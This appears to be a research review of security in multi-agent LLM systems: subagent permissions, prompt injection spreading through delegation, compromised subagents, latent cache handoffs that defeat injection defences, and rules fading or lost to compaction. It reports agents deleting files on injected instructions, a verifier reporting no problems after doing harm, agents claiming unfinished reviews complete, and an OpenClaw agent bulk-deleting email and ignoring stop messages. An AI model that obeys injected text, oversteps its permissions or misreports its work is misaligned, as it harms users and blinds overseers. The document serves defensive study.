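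| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes | Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copying of memory | Demonstrated | Limited, because subagents start from a prompt for their role | Limited in the same way |
| Tools beyond the role | Demonstrated | Present, but some critical commands need the user's confirmation | Present, but harder to exploit |
| Outdated copies | Demonstrated with a shared file | Present | Present |
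| Ending a sibling's work | Demonstrated | Excluded by design | Excluded by design |

Both frameworks support only task-oriented subagents. The attack on a sibling cannot start without a session-based subagent, which accepts new instructions in its own conversation. Subagents in both frameworks also start with narrow prompts, so an injection spreads to them only if the parent includes it in the prompt.

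Cai and colleagues attribute this relative safety to missing features. Hermes and Agent Zero don't check whether one subagent may end another, but they also don't offer session-based subagents, the kind that could be told to do so. If the developers add such subagents later, they will need to add the check too. Until then, leaving the feature out is a good defence, and it takes less work to maintain than a permission system.

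### A registry, a memory filter and a log

Cai and colleagues propose three defences and explain how the relevant one would have stopped each demonstrated attack. They do not measure how many attacks or how much legitimate work the defences would block, or how much they would slow a system down.

The first is a registry that fixes a subagent's permissions at creation. When a parent starts a subagent $b$, the harness records $b$'s capabilities and the tools its role allows, $\phi(b) = \tau(\rho(b))$. A parent cannot grant anything it doesn't hold, and nobody can change the record afterwards. Before every action, the harness checks the record and refuses anything it doesn't allow. A subagent may end only its own children. If it asks to end any other subagent, the harness refers the request to the parent the two share.

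Cai and colleagues state as a theorem, without proof, that no subagent can do more than its record allows. This holds only if every action goes through the check and the record describes actions finely enough. Command-line access is the obvious difficulty, because a subagent with that one permitted tool can do what many forbidden tools do. Someone also has to decide which tools each role needs. If the attacker controls the main agent, limiting what a parent can grant offers little protection, since the main agent often holds almost every permission.

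Because the record is fixed, injected text cannot make the harness give a running subagent another tool, but the parent cannot take a tool away either. If a subagent starts to look suspicious, the parent has to end it.

The closest equivalent to the registry that has been measured is the tool restriction in Paul and Nandy's financial system. That restriction had no effect on attacks through messages, and the registry would probably have the same limitation.

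The second defence filters memory by role. The harness divides the parent's memory into segments and gives each a sensitivity label, such as public, task-local or privileged. A subagent receives only the segments that its role is cleared to see:

$$m(b) = \{\text{seg} \in m(a) : \ell(\text{seg}) \sqsubseteq \rho(b)\}$$

Here $\ell(\text{seg})$ is the segment's label, and $\sqsubseteq$ means that the label is no higher than the role's clearance. In the joke test, the keyword rule would have had a task-local label above the joke teller's clearance, so the subagent would not have received the rule.

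This works only if the labels are correct when the harness writes them, a problem Cai and colleagues leave to future work. Even correct labels might not stop injections, because they rank information by how secret it is, and injections tend to arrive in material that isn't secret. A supplier's web page is public, so an accurate label would let it through to every subagent. To stop injections, the labels would also have to record how far the harness can trust the source.

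The third defence deals with outdated copies. The harness keeps a shared log to which entries can be added but never removed, and records there every update or revocation of a memory segment. Before a subagent acts on an item $c$ that it inherited at time $t_0$, it checks that nobody has revoked the item since:

$$\text{valid}(c,b,t_0) \iff \nexists\, \langle \text{revoke}, \text{seg}(c), t \rangle \in \mathcal{V} \text{ with } t > t_0$$

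where $\mathcal{V}$ is the log. As written, the formula detects only revocations. The proposed fix for the status file relies on noticing an update, so the definition would have to cover updates as well.

Cai and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that an injection becomes "inert" once the parent revokes it. Somebody has to find the injection first, and by then the subagent may have acted on it or restated it in notes that the log doesn't connect to the original. If the revoked text stays in the context window, the model continues to process it. They acknowledge that an agent's response to an outdated item may depend on the model, and suggest a stronger version in which the harness rejects any action based on such an item. That version would have caught the status file error, however the main agent interpreted the warning.

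### What OpenClaw has changed since

The researchers report that they informed the maintainers of the affected frameworks before publishing. OpenClaw's maintainers do not appear to have replied publicly to the study, but the framework's defaults have changed during 2026, some for the better.

The clearest improvement is in protecting sibling subagents from each other. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, a subagent can now cancel only work within its own part of the tree, and a leaf subagent cannot cancel work that belongs to another session.

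Under the current rules, ordinary subagents start with a clean conversation unless the parent asks for a fork. Subagents bound to a chat thread, the session-based kind that told the history jokes in the study, still start as forks by default, so they inherit the parent's whole conversation. Operators can change this default, and a parent can ask for a clean start.

Users can't always rely on a fork to pass a standing rule to a subagent. If the parent's conversation exceeds a size limit, OpenClaw starts the subagent with a clean conversation even when the parent requested a fork. OpenClaw reports the mode it used, but a parent that overlooks this may proceed as if the subagent had received the rule.

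Clean subagents get some files from the agent's workspace. A copy of the OpenClaw documentation from late May 2026 lists five, including files about the agent's persona and its user. According to its release notes, OpenClaw 2026.5.24-beta.2 cut the default to two, one with general instructions and one about tools. This removes several routes for unwanted text, but it also means that a standing rule saved in the user file no longer reaches subagents by default.

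Tool access has changed less. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* starts from the policy of the parent or target agent and then removes a fixed set of tools, including those for administering the system, scheduling jobs and messaging other sessions. Ordinary settings cannot restore them. The command line and file tools are not in the removed set, so a subagent can have them if the starting policy allows them. Operators can define a shorter list of allowed tools, but OpenClaw does not derive one from the subagent's task. Credentials also remain shared, and no setting isolates them.

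One newer OpenClaw option conflicts with the study's registry. An operator can block an agent from running commands or editing files, yet let it delegate to a named coding agent that can do both. The registry's rule would prevent this, because an agent cannot grant tools it doesn't hold. OpenClaw's arrangement has the advantage that the agent handling outside messages cannot run anything itself. But if an injection controls what that agent writes in its delegation message, the coding agent may still run the attacker's commands. OpenClaw limits the exception: the operator must name each target, the coding agent cannot pass the permission to a third agent, and removing the permission stops later actions that depend on it.

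Subagents can still hold outdated copies, though a full reset now helps. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, resetting a conversation cancels its unfinished subagents. Resetting a parent also cuts its surviving subagents off from the memory they could reach through it. A reset is much cruder than a log of revoked items, because the user loses the whole conversation to remove one bad paragraph. Some permissions can also become outdated. If an operator changes which tools a sender may use, subagents already running for that sender generally keep the old rules, although current global and sandbox restrictions still apply.

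Meanwhile, the trees of subagents can grow much larger. According to the older documentation, the main agent could have up to five active subagents at a time, and those subagents could not start others. The default now allows five levels, still with up to five active subagents per agent. If every agent used its full allowance, one main agent could in principle have 3,905 active descendants, up from five. Clean starts make an injection less likely to spread through all of them, but every extra level adds delegation messages that could carry one.

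Several security fixes concerned restrictions that were not passed down to subagents, which the study covers only briefly. GitLab's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026) records that an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, could start a subagent outside it. OpenClaw now refuses such requests. Before version 2026.3.22, leaf subagents could send messages beyond their permitted scope, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35662* (2026). Until 2026.4.22, restricted subagents could start sessions in external agents that did not inherit limits on depth, number of children or permitted targets, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026). Each flaw let a subagent escape a limit by delegating or communicating, even if it had inherited no hostile text.

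According to the release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, a change in September 2026 lets agents with session tools read and search the conversations of other agents on the same installation by default, including those of other users. Ordinary subagents that can still start their own subagents have some of these tools. A subagent that inherits none of its parent's conversation may therefore still be able to look up an injection that another agent has read, unless the operator narrows the setting.

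## Parent agents that accept a compromised subagent's work: two studies from autumn 2026

A parent agent usually knows what its subagents did only from their reports. If an instruction injected into a freezer supplier's page makes a subagent delete a file, but the subagent's report covers only warranties, the parent has little reason to investigate. It could compare several subagents' reports, ask one subagent to check another's work, or open the source itself. In one study from autumn 2026, parent agents often kept relying on a compromised subagent after another had contradicted it. In the other, a main agent trained to ignore injected instructions followed them because a subagent had read the content for it.

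### Labels that decide who gets heard

Many harnesses show the parent a list of the subagents it can call, and each subagent's description may name the model it runs on. An attacker who can alter these descriptions may be able to influence which subagent the parent chooses. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) examine whether the parent relies on the label or the evidence when it decides whose work to act on.

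Their benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks built from 30 scenarios, such as a web page with an injection or a malicious add-on. In each task, the parent has four subagents and cannot open or change files itself. The researchers secretly tell one subagent to ignore risks, pursue the attacker's goal or seek more authority, while the other three work for the user. The benchmark therefore mostly measures what happens after a subagent is compromised, and provides less evidence about how easily that happens. The subagents' labels, which may be hidden, true or false, can give a subagent's model, its tier (a developer's strongest model or a cheaper one) or whether it comes from the same model family as the parent.

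Eight models from OpenAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax served as parent agents. The team ran all eight in the OpenCode harness and some also in OpenClaw and Pi, for a total of 16 systems. Each system attempted every task once, and 27,826 of the 30,240 runs were valid. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded them.

False family labels had the largest effect on which subagent's response the parent obtained. The parent obtained the compromised subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The share of tasks in which that response determined the system's action rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%.

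Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the label alone, but their design doesn't fully support that. Each scenario has 63 tasks, one for each combination of seven label settings, three harmful goals and three rules on how many subagents to consult. Each combination therefore can't be tested with all four sets of underlying models. In the paper's side-by-side examples, the models change along with the label, and sometimes the compromised subagent's place in the list changes too.

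### Contradicted, but still in charge

The parent adopted the compromised subagent's advice or let it govern the action in 72.0% of the runs in which the evidence contradicted that subagent. This average over the 16 systems is the study's headline figure. The rate ranged from 48.0% for Minimax-M3 in OpenClaw to 100.0% for Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode.

A run counts toward this number even if the parent adopted the advice and nothing bad happened, so the number is not a rate of harm. This helps explain why the two Kimi models had the highest rates and the lowest harm scores in OpenCode. The paper lists only 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after being contradicted. If that is the same event, the percentages for individual systems are based on fairly few runs. The grading looks reasonable, since human experts agreed with the model's grade on this measure in 92.7% of 96 sampled runs.

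The parent often received no evidence against any subagent's response. In OpenCode, this happened in 73.2% of tasks when the parent could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 48.8% when it had to consult all four. Without such evidence, the parent never reassigned the work.

Consulting more subagents improved the parent's choices but did not make the outcome much safer. In tasks where at least one response was unsafe, the parent adopted unsafe advice 33.5% of the time when it consulted all four subagents, down from 63.8%, but the share of tasks in which the risk reached the final state fell by only five percentage points. Among tasks with a dangerous recommendation, a safer response was available in 84.0% and decided the outcome in 25.0%.

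Timing explains part of this gap. The risk reached the final state in 13.4% of tasks when the correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% when the correction came afterwards. Subagents can act before they report. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harmful change remained in 96.1% of cases.

The team tried three remedies with Minimax-M3 as the parent. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores across the three harnesses, but the harm score rose slightly in two of them. Proving that the labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three, perhaps because a certified label looks more trustworthy even though it doesn't show whether the subagent has been compromised. Requiring a check before each change to the workspace barely affected the harm score, which fell by 0.3 points in OpenCode and rose by 1.0 in the other two harnesses.

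### A worker and a verifier that both obeyed the page

One run shows how a check can fail even when labels are not involved. The parent, Minimax-M3, worked in Pi with four Minimax-M2.5 subagents whose identities were hidden. The user asked for Python best practices from a local web page, which also contained an instruction to delete a file in the workspace.

The parent sent one subagent to do the work, and it fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the content the user wanted. The parent then asked a second subagent to verify the result. The verifier fetched the page itself, confirmed its title, its headings and the nine requested topics, and followed the same instruction to delete the file. The parent accepted both reports and gave the user a confident summary that didn't mention the deletion, and nobody restored the file.

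The researchers had secretly given one of the four subagents the injection's goal, but the published account doesn't identify which. Since only one had it, at least one of the two that obeyed the page must have done so without being given that goal. It is also unclear whether either subagent's report mentioned the deletion. If neither did, the parent saw no contrary evidence, because it couldn't inspect the workspace. Mao and colleagues treat the run as a case of authority persisting despite contrary evidence, but that evidence may have appeared only in the full record that the grader read.

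In another run, the verifier caused the only harm. The user wanted one script made read-only, but a poisoned memory file contained an instruction to let anyone change a configuration file. The parent, GPT-5.6-Luna, assigned the job to a worker, which did it correctly. The verifier then followed the poisoned instruction, made the configuration file writable by anyone, and reported no problems.

### Why a second reader of the same page is a weak check

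The worker and the verifier read the same text, and in the Python run they were also the same model, so an injection that worked on the first was likely to work on the second. If each obeys a certain injection 30% of the time, both could obey it in close to 30% of runs, compared with 9% if they failed independently.

In the Python run, the verifier also checked the wrong thing. It reread the page, which is a good way to check whether a summary covers the right topics but cannot show whether the worker did something else along the way. Detecting that requires comparing the workspace before and after the worker's task, ideally with a program or a read-only agent that never opens the page.

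Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a general definition of a report that adds no evidence. Let $\Theta$ be the fact in question, $R$ the reports already received and $Z$ a new one. The new report is redundant if

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

where $I$ is the information that $Z$ provides about $\Theta$ once $R$ is known. Three analysts who all rely on one credit rating can write three very different reports, and three who studied separate evidence can write nearly identical ones. A parent that sees only the reports therefore can't generally tell confirmation from repetition. In one of Bara's experiments, a method that treated every report as independent became badly overconfident when they all came from one document. Its stated ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with one report and 26% of the time with 32.

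Giving the second check a different data source helps more than giving it a different model. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, had two checks vote on actions that would have been unsafe, with both votes required for approval. When the checks shared a model and a data source, they approved 74.2% of these actions. Changing only the second check's model reduced this to 62.9%, changing only its source reduced it to 33.3%, and changing both reduced it to 22.9%.

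These faults were outdated or incomplete data, not attacks, and the checking models were small, with about 4 billion parameters. The effect did not appear in a test on financial documents, where the small models judged poorly whatever source they had. An independent source helps only if the checker can interpret it. For conditions that software can test exactly, Zheng and colleagues got the best results by having the database check them at the moment of the change, which allowed no unsafe changes in 216 trials.

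Having more agents read the same content doesn't solve the problem either, even when the content contains no hidden instructions. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), five agents read the same feed of truthful social media posts, which the researchers had arranged to suggest an unproven rumour. More than half of the rumours were still accepted after a majority vote or a review by another agent that saw the same posts.

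A verifier may also report a check it did not do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents had to review a set of files. The agents skipped some files in 68% of runs, and in four out of five of those runs they either said the review was complete or did not mention the omission.

### What a parent notices when it reads the source

A strong parent agent can be much better at spotting suspicious material than the subagent reading for it. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this in Claude Code with questions about invented facts. The answers were in a folder of files, where they had also placed forged records. Each forgery had two visible flaws: it was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that all genuine records had.

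In one test, five of the 35 files in the folder were forged. When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it pointed out the missing reference in all 180 runs and gave the forged answer once. When it had to delegate the reading to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, it gave the forged answer in 75 of 180 runs. When the subagent was a second Opus 5, the parent never gave the forged answer, so delegation alone did not cause the errors.

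Haiku's reports mentioned the missing reference in only 96 of the 180 runs. Naik and colleagues saw the same kind of loss when a weaker subagent's paraphrase hid an injection. But the parent still gave the forged answer in 21 of the 96 runs where Haiku's report included this warning.

In a related simulation, five models acting as parent agents summarised the work of an agent that had accepted a false answer. They repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases, but made no errors in 780 trials when they were shown the source record. In a smaller test in a real harness, a warning that the files might be unreliable reduced errors from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40.

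This advantage depends on the forgery having flaws the parent can detect. When Wang and Mannby removed both flaws from one type of forgery, it fooled Opus 5 in 175 of 180 runs, even though the model read the files itself. The tests also concern false information, and the agents resisted explicit instructions planted in the files wherever the researchers tried them.

### Passing on internal state in place of text

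All of these subagents reported to the parent in text. Researchers are developing a faster method, the *latent handoff*, in which the subagent passes the parent part of its internal state.

When a model processes text, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at each layer. It stores them in a *key-value cache* and uses them to generate each new token. This cache is the model's working representation of the text, and building it takes time, especially for long documents. A main agent could therefore save work by reusing a subagent's cache instead of processing the same text again.

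Different models represent text differently, so one model normally can't use another's cache. A *mapper*, a smaller program fitted on text that both models have processed, translates between them. If $x$ is the task and the fetched page, a main agent $T$ that reads for itself answers from its own cache $C_T(x)$. After a latent handoff from subagent $S$ through mapper $M$, it answers from

$$\hat{C}_T(x) = M(C_S(x))$$

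In the freezer example, the subagent would open the supplier's page, and the main agent would write its recommendation from a translation of the subagent's cache. The main agent would have access to much of the content, possibly including the injection, without processing the page's text.

### A defence that stays with the reader

*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how a compromised subagent affects a main agent trained to resist prompt injection. The main agent was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore instructions in a separate section of its prompt for untrusted data. The subagent was the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which has no such training.

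For the main test, the researchers took 208 tasks with accompanying data and planted a harmless instruction in the data to print one word. They presented the instruction in eight ways, then ran all 1,664 cases both with the main agent reading the data itself and with the subagent reading it and handing over its cache. A second test used 3,000 questions about paragraphs containing other injected tasks. The table shows how often the answering model followed the injection.

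| Model that read the data | Model that answered | Printing test | Injected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | The same model | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | The same model | 34.7% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, undefended | Meta-SecAlign-8B, through four mappers fitted on web text | 26.2–29.7% | 6.7–12.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, undefended | Meta-SecAlign-8B, through four mappers fitted on chats | 1.9–44.2% | 10.6–20.1% |
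| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | Meta-SecAlign-8B, without a mapper | 31.9% | 19.7% |

The defended model followed the printing instruction almost as often as its undefended original with the mappers fitted on web text, which are the published default. The model often refused the whole request with the mapper that gave the 1.9% figure, so that low figure is not a sign of resistance.

The last row shows why the protection disappeared. Meta-SecAlign-8B can directly use the cache of its undefended original, so translation errors cannot explain the result. The prompt still marked the data as untrusted, but the model that read it had not been trained to treat that section differently. The defence apparently works mostly while the model reads, by giving untrusted text a different internal representation. If another model does the reading, the main agent starts from a representation without that difference.

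This failure differs from the one in TrustFork, where the parent sometimes had a contradicting report but still relied on the wrong subagent. Better judgement could have changed that result. In the latent handoff, the main agent may be as careful as its training can make it, but the untrusted text is read by a subagent without that training. Asking the main agent to weigh its subagents' evidence more carefully would probably not restore the defence. Letting it read the untrusted text itself would, but the time saved would be lost. An operator could also use a defended model as the subagent, which the study didn't test.

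Baser and colleagues built a filter that corrects the translated cache before the main agent uses it. They had trained it against harmful requests, and it stopped injections mainly by making the model refuse. The milder version cut the injections' success rate in the printing test from 29.6% to 10.0%. The stricter version cut it to zero, but made the model refuse 94% of the inputs with an injection and 18% of those without.

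The injection tests cover one subagent model and one defended model, both small, and the agents tested only wrote answers. The tests show that the defence can fail, but not that a hijacked agent would delete files or send email. The study also did not test the same subagent sending an ordinary text report, so it can't show how much riskier a latent handoff is than current delegation.

Current coding assistants, including Claude Code and OpenAI's agents, delegate in text. Serving systems already move caches between machines, but normally so that the same model can reuse them, which means the cache still comes from that model's own processing of the input. Passing caches between different models is mostly a research technique, although Baser and colleagues cite a company that began describing a hosted version in November 2026.

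## Prohibitions that fade as a conversation grows

Most of the failures described so far began with hostile text, but an agent can also break a standing rule without being attacked, even while the rule is still in its context window. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that agents followed prohibitions less often as a conversation grew, but mostly kept following rules that required an action. Mistral Large 3's compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply.

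### Eight rules and three kinds of conversation

Gamage calls a rule of the form "never do X" an *omission constraint* and a rule of the form "always do Y" a *commission constraint*. In a company's security policy, a ban on forwarding user data is an omission constraint, and a requirement to include the incident number in every response is a commission constraint.

In the experiment, each model acted as an assistant to engineers investigating a failed web application. At turn 2, it read a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions, all about the form of its responses. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the response against the rules, which was possible to do exactly because they concerned only formatting. Developers don't train models to follow these particular rules, so compliance has to come from the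 policy in the conversation.

The study covers 12 models from 8 providers, usually with 30 conversations for each combination of model, depth and arm. Gamage gives the total as 4,416 trials, although the counts listed for the individual models add up to 4,776. The three arms separate possible causes:

- **Control:** the conversation contains only the investigation, so differences between depths show the effect of a growing conversation.
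- **Tool descriptions:** the context also contains 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, averaging 482 tokens each. The difference from the control shows what they add.
- **Padding:** neutral text of similar length replaces the descriptions. If length alone caused the extra failures, padding would cause just as many.

The padding condition tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Length explained 38% of the extra failures with Gemini and none with Llama, and the content of the tool descriptions explained the rest. Agents normally carry many tool descriptions, so this is another reason to give a subagent only the tools it needs.

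### One rule accounts for most of the fall

The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed each rule in the control arm.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an audit marker | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Begin with a status line | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
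| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No use of "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The headline fall from 73% to 33% concerns only the ban on bullet points. Average compliance across all five prohibitions fell from 95% to 80%, and then to 71% at turn 25. The bans on bullet points and code blocks may have faded most because the request was for a technical summary, which models often write using both. The ban on "however" didn't go against a habit in the same way.

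Gamage reports results for individual rules from only four models. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet ban fell from 60% to 10% between turns 5 and 25, but it also left out the required audit marker in more than half of its responses at every depth. Nemotron 120B's compliance fluctuated without a clear trend. Gemma 4 31B had only two violations in 363 trials. Gamage suggests that Gemma's server may keep re-inserting the system prompt, but that would not have helped, because the rules were in a file.

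For the other eight models, the study reports only how often a response broke at least one rule. Every GPT-4o-mini response did, even at turn 5, so the test could not detect any fading. Kimi K2.5's rate never exceeded 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4's ranged from 10% to 40%. The evidence that requirements outlast prohibitions therefore comes from three models, and only Mistral Large 3 shows the pattern cleanly.

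### Why an audit can miss the failure

At turn 25, Mistral Large 3 gave the incident number in every response but obeyed the bullet ban in one response out of five. An audit that checked only for the number would have missed the violations. Obeying a prohibition produces no output to count, so an audit has to look for the forbidden action itself. For the employee's rule against outside email, the auditor would check the log of sent messages.

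The asymmetry between requirements and prohibitions may arise partly because a required phrase appears in the model's earlier responses, which then serve as examples to copy, while an obeyed prohibition leaves no example. Once a model has broken a ban on bullet points, it may also copy them in later responses, which Gamage acknowledges could inflate the failure rates at later turns. The study's design cannot separate copying from a general loss of attention to the policy.

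Asking an agent whether it remembers a rule is a poor check of whether it still follows the rule. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models revise research proposals over six turns while a simulated user pushed for more novelty or detail. When asked, the models restated their instructions with 97.3% accuracy, yet many of their proposals stretched or broke those instructions. In 229 cases, a proposal departed from a rule that the model's closing checklist covered. The checklist marked the rule as met in 223 of these cases and as violated in none. If a subagent put such a checklist in its report, the checklist would not warn the parent agent that a rule had been broken.

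### Whether other studies agree

A simple argument for fading is that the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the context as the conversation grows. *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models* (2025) gives this share as $s/l$ for a system prompt of fixed length $s$ in a context of length $l$. In Anthropic's example session, the 4,200-token system prompt would be 42% of the context after 10,000 tokens and about 2% of a full 200,000-token window. This share doesn't measure the prompt's influence, because models don't spread their attention evenly and Gamage's padding arm suggests that the kind of text matters as well.

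Fading also appears in experiments under other conditions. *IHDec* (2026) reports that models gave system instructions less priority in multi-turn conversations than in single exchanges, especially when the user had contradicted the instructions twice. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that guided people's reflection in a randomised trial, and found that it drifted further from its system prompt as sessions went on. The agent gave its scripted ending in 98% of sessions but did not reliably follow rules about its manner, such as not being overly agreeable.

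Newer models do better on average. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks with one lasting rule. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64% to 54%. In a further test of numerical, formatting and logical rules, the other six scored 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. In 70 of the 79 failures in the main test, the model could still state the rule. Jia et al. (2026), in *One Battle After Another*, also found that the gaps between models widened as conversations got longer.

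These tests still mostly concern the wording and format of answers. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested actions in simulated email, file, finance and other systems. A user might tell an agent to get approval before deleting any email, talk about other things, and later ask it to continue cleaning the inbox. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the rule appeared only in the long earlier conversation, compared with 1.0% when the user restated the rule and 1.0% when the conversation was short. Four other large models had rates of 8.9% to 9.7% in the long conversations when the user didn't restate the rule. These conversations had only about 6,000 tokens, so current models can fail to follow a safety rule long before their context windows fill up.

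The evidence for Gamage's asymmetry is much weaker. In Kruthof's experiment, models broke prohibitions less often than any other type of rule, in 2.5% of checks compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) added extra tasks to single prompts and found that compliance with bans on certain words hardly fell, while compliance with some rules about ending or structuring an answer fell by up to 50 percentage points. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every token the model writes, whereas a required ending must be produced only once, after hundreds of tokens of other work. Mittal had only six prompts per rule, so the exact sizes are uncertain. In a preregistered replication, DeepSeek V4 Pro reversed the asymmetry, following prohibitions 39% of the time at a depth of 10 but never producing the required output.

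More plausibly, prohibitions and requirements alike generally fail when following them takes effort or goes against what the model would otherwise do. That would fit the bullet ban in Gamage's test and the required endings in Mittal's, though neither study was designed to test this.

Gamage's study has other limits. It has a single author and covers at most 25 turns, although its checks are exact and its data are public. The models also read the policy from a file, using a tool. Developers train models to give instructions in tool results less weight than a system prompt, so some violations may reflect caution about file contents rather than fading. Gamage acknowledges that the results may not apply to rules such as never revealing a password.

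### Repeating the rules in time

Gamage proposes repeating the rules before they become unreliable and defines a *safe turn depth* to set the deadline. This is the turn at which compliance with the bullet ban falls through 50% in the arm with tool descriptions. If compliance is $c_1$ at turn $d_1$, above 50%, and $c_2$ at the next tested turn $d_2$, below 50%, the safe turn depth is

$$d^* = d_1 + \frac{c_1 - 50}{c_1 - c_2}\,(d_2 - d_1)$$

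Mistral Large 3 complied in 53% of trials at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13, which gives a safe depth of 10.6. Gamage also reports 7.1 for Qwen 3.5, but that number matches the control arm. With tool descriptions, Qwen complied in only 10% of trials at turn 5, so it had no safe depth in the tested range.

The name is misleading because the model breaks the rule half the time at this depth, which is too often for a ban on outside email to be useful. An operator would need to choose a tolerable failure rate and measure how long a conversation can get before the actual rule fails that often. The limit should also be set in tokens, since token count predicted failures better than turn count did. For Mistral Large 3, 10.6 turns came to about 15,000 tokens.

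Gamage reports that repeating the rules before the conversation reaches this depth restores compliance, but none of the three arms included repetition. Shen and colleagues give the clearest measurements, which come from a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in the long conversations where the user did not restate the rule.

| Protection | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
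| Generic reminder | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| Search for three relevant earlier turns | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| Restoring the specific rule | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Checking actions before they run | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Restoring the rule and checking actions | 81.2% | 1.9% |

To restore a rule, a language model extracts it from the user's message and stores it outside the conversation, with a note on the tasks and actions it covers. When a later task matches, the system adds the rule to the new request. The generic reminder did little, probably because the model still had to find the right rule. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which studied simulated characters, also found that repeating the full instructions worked modestly better than a general reminder, though that result is still tentative.

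In Mittal's single prompts, putting the rule at the top and a reminder at the end raised compliance from 67–88% to 90–100%. Kruthof found that going back over the instructions after turns 2 and 4 cut the rate of broken or stretched rules from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. These models could already restate the rules, so a reminder gave them little new information. Zhu and Yuan also found that restating the rule fully corrected only 53.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures.

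Repeating a rule can do harm if the rule has changed. When Zhu and Yuan kept repeating a rule that the user had replaced, the models followed the old version in 74.3% of cases. Updating the stored rule reduced that rate to zero.

### What follows for a long-running subagent

A subagent with a fresh context has an advantage if the delegation message contains the rule, because the rule is still recent when the subagent starts work and a short task leaves little time for it to fade. A subagent loses this advantage if it reads web pages for hours or keeps taking new requests in the same session. A subagent researching freezers could easily pass 15,000 tokens by opening several manuals before it writes its report.

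The harness can repeat the rule during the task, preferably just before the action it governs. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, that does this with short reminders, because repeating the whole system prompt every few turns would waste tokens. Its developers found that the agent complied better when the reminders arrived as user messages instead of system messages. A subagent's reminders should come from the parent's current rules, since the copy in the delegation message may be out of date.

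Even a small remaining failure rate adds up over a long task. If the chance of a violation is at least $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ opportunities, however the earlier ones went, then

$$P(\text{at least one violation}) \geq 1 - (1-\epsilon)^n$$

If the chance of a violation at each opportunity is $\epsilon = 1\%$, close to GPT-5.5's rate when the rule is restated, the chance of at least one violation in 100 opportunities is 63%. A rule against an irreversible action therefore also needs a check outside the model. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes such a check for a robot arm. The software stores an obstacle's position outside the conversation and verifies the planned route before the arm moves.

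Gamage, Shen and colleagues, and Zhu and Yuan all tested single agents in conversations without hostile text. Their results don't show how quickly a rule fades when it arrives in a delegation message and is followed mostly by web pages. They also don't show whether an injection is more likely to succeed late in a task, after the rule forbidding the requested action has faded.

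## Rules lost when the context is summarised: an inbox deletion and the compaction experiments

Compaction can remove a rule from the context window, whereas a rule that fades is still there. After compaction, an agent that has obeyed a rule all session may break it at the next request. This apparently happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Her OpenClaw agent began deleting email without waiting for the approval she had told it to get. Several research groups have since measured how often summaries omit such rules and what agents do afterwards.

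### What Yue reported

Yue described the incident on X on 23 February, and Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshots. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction".

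The screenshots show the agent running commands to delete old email in bulk while Yue tries to stop it from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she sent three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes.

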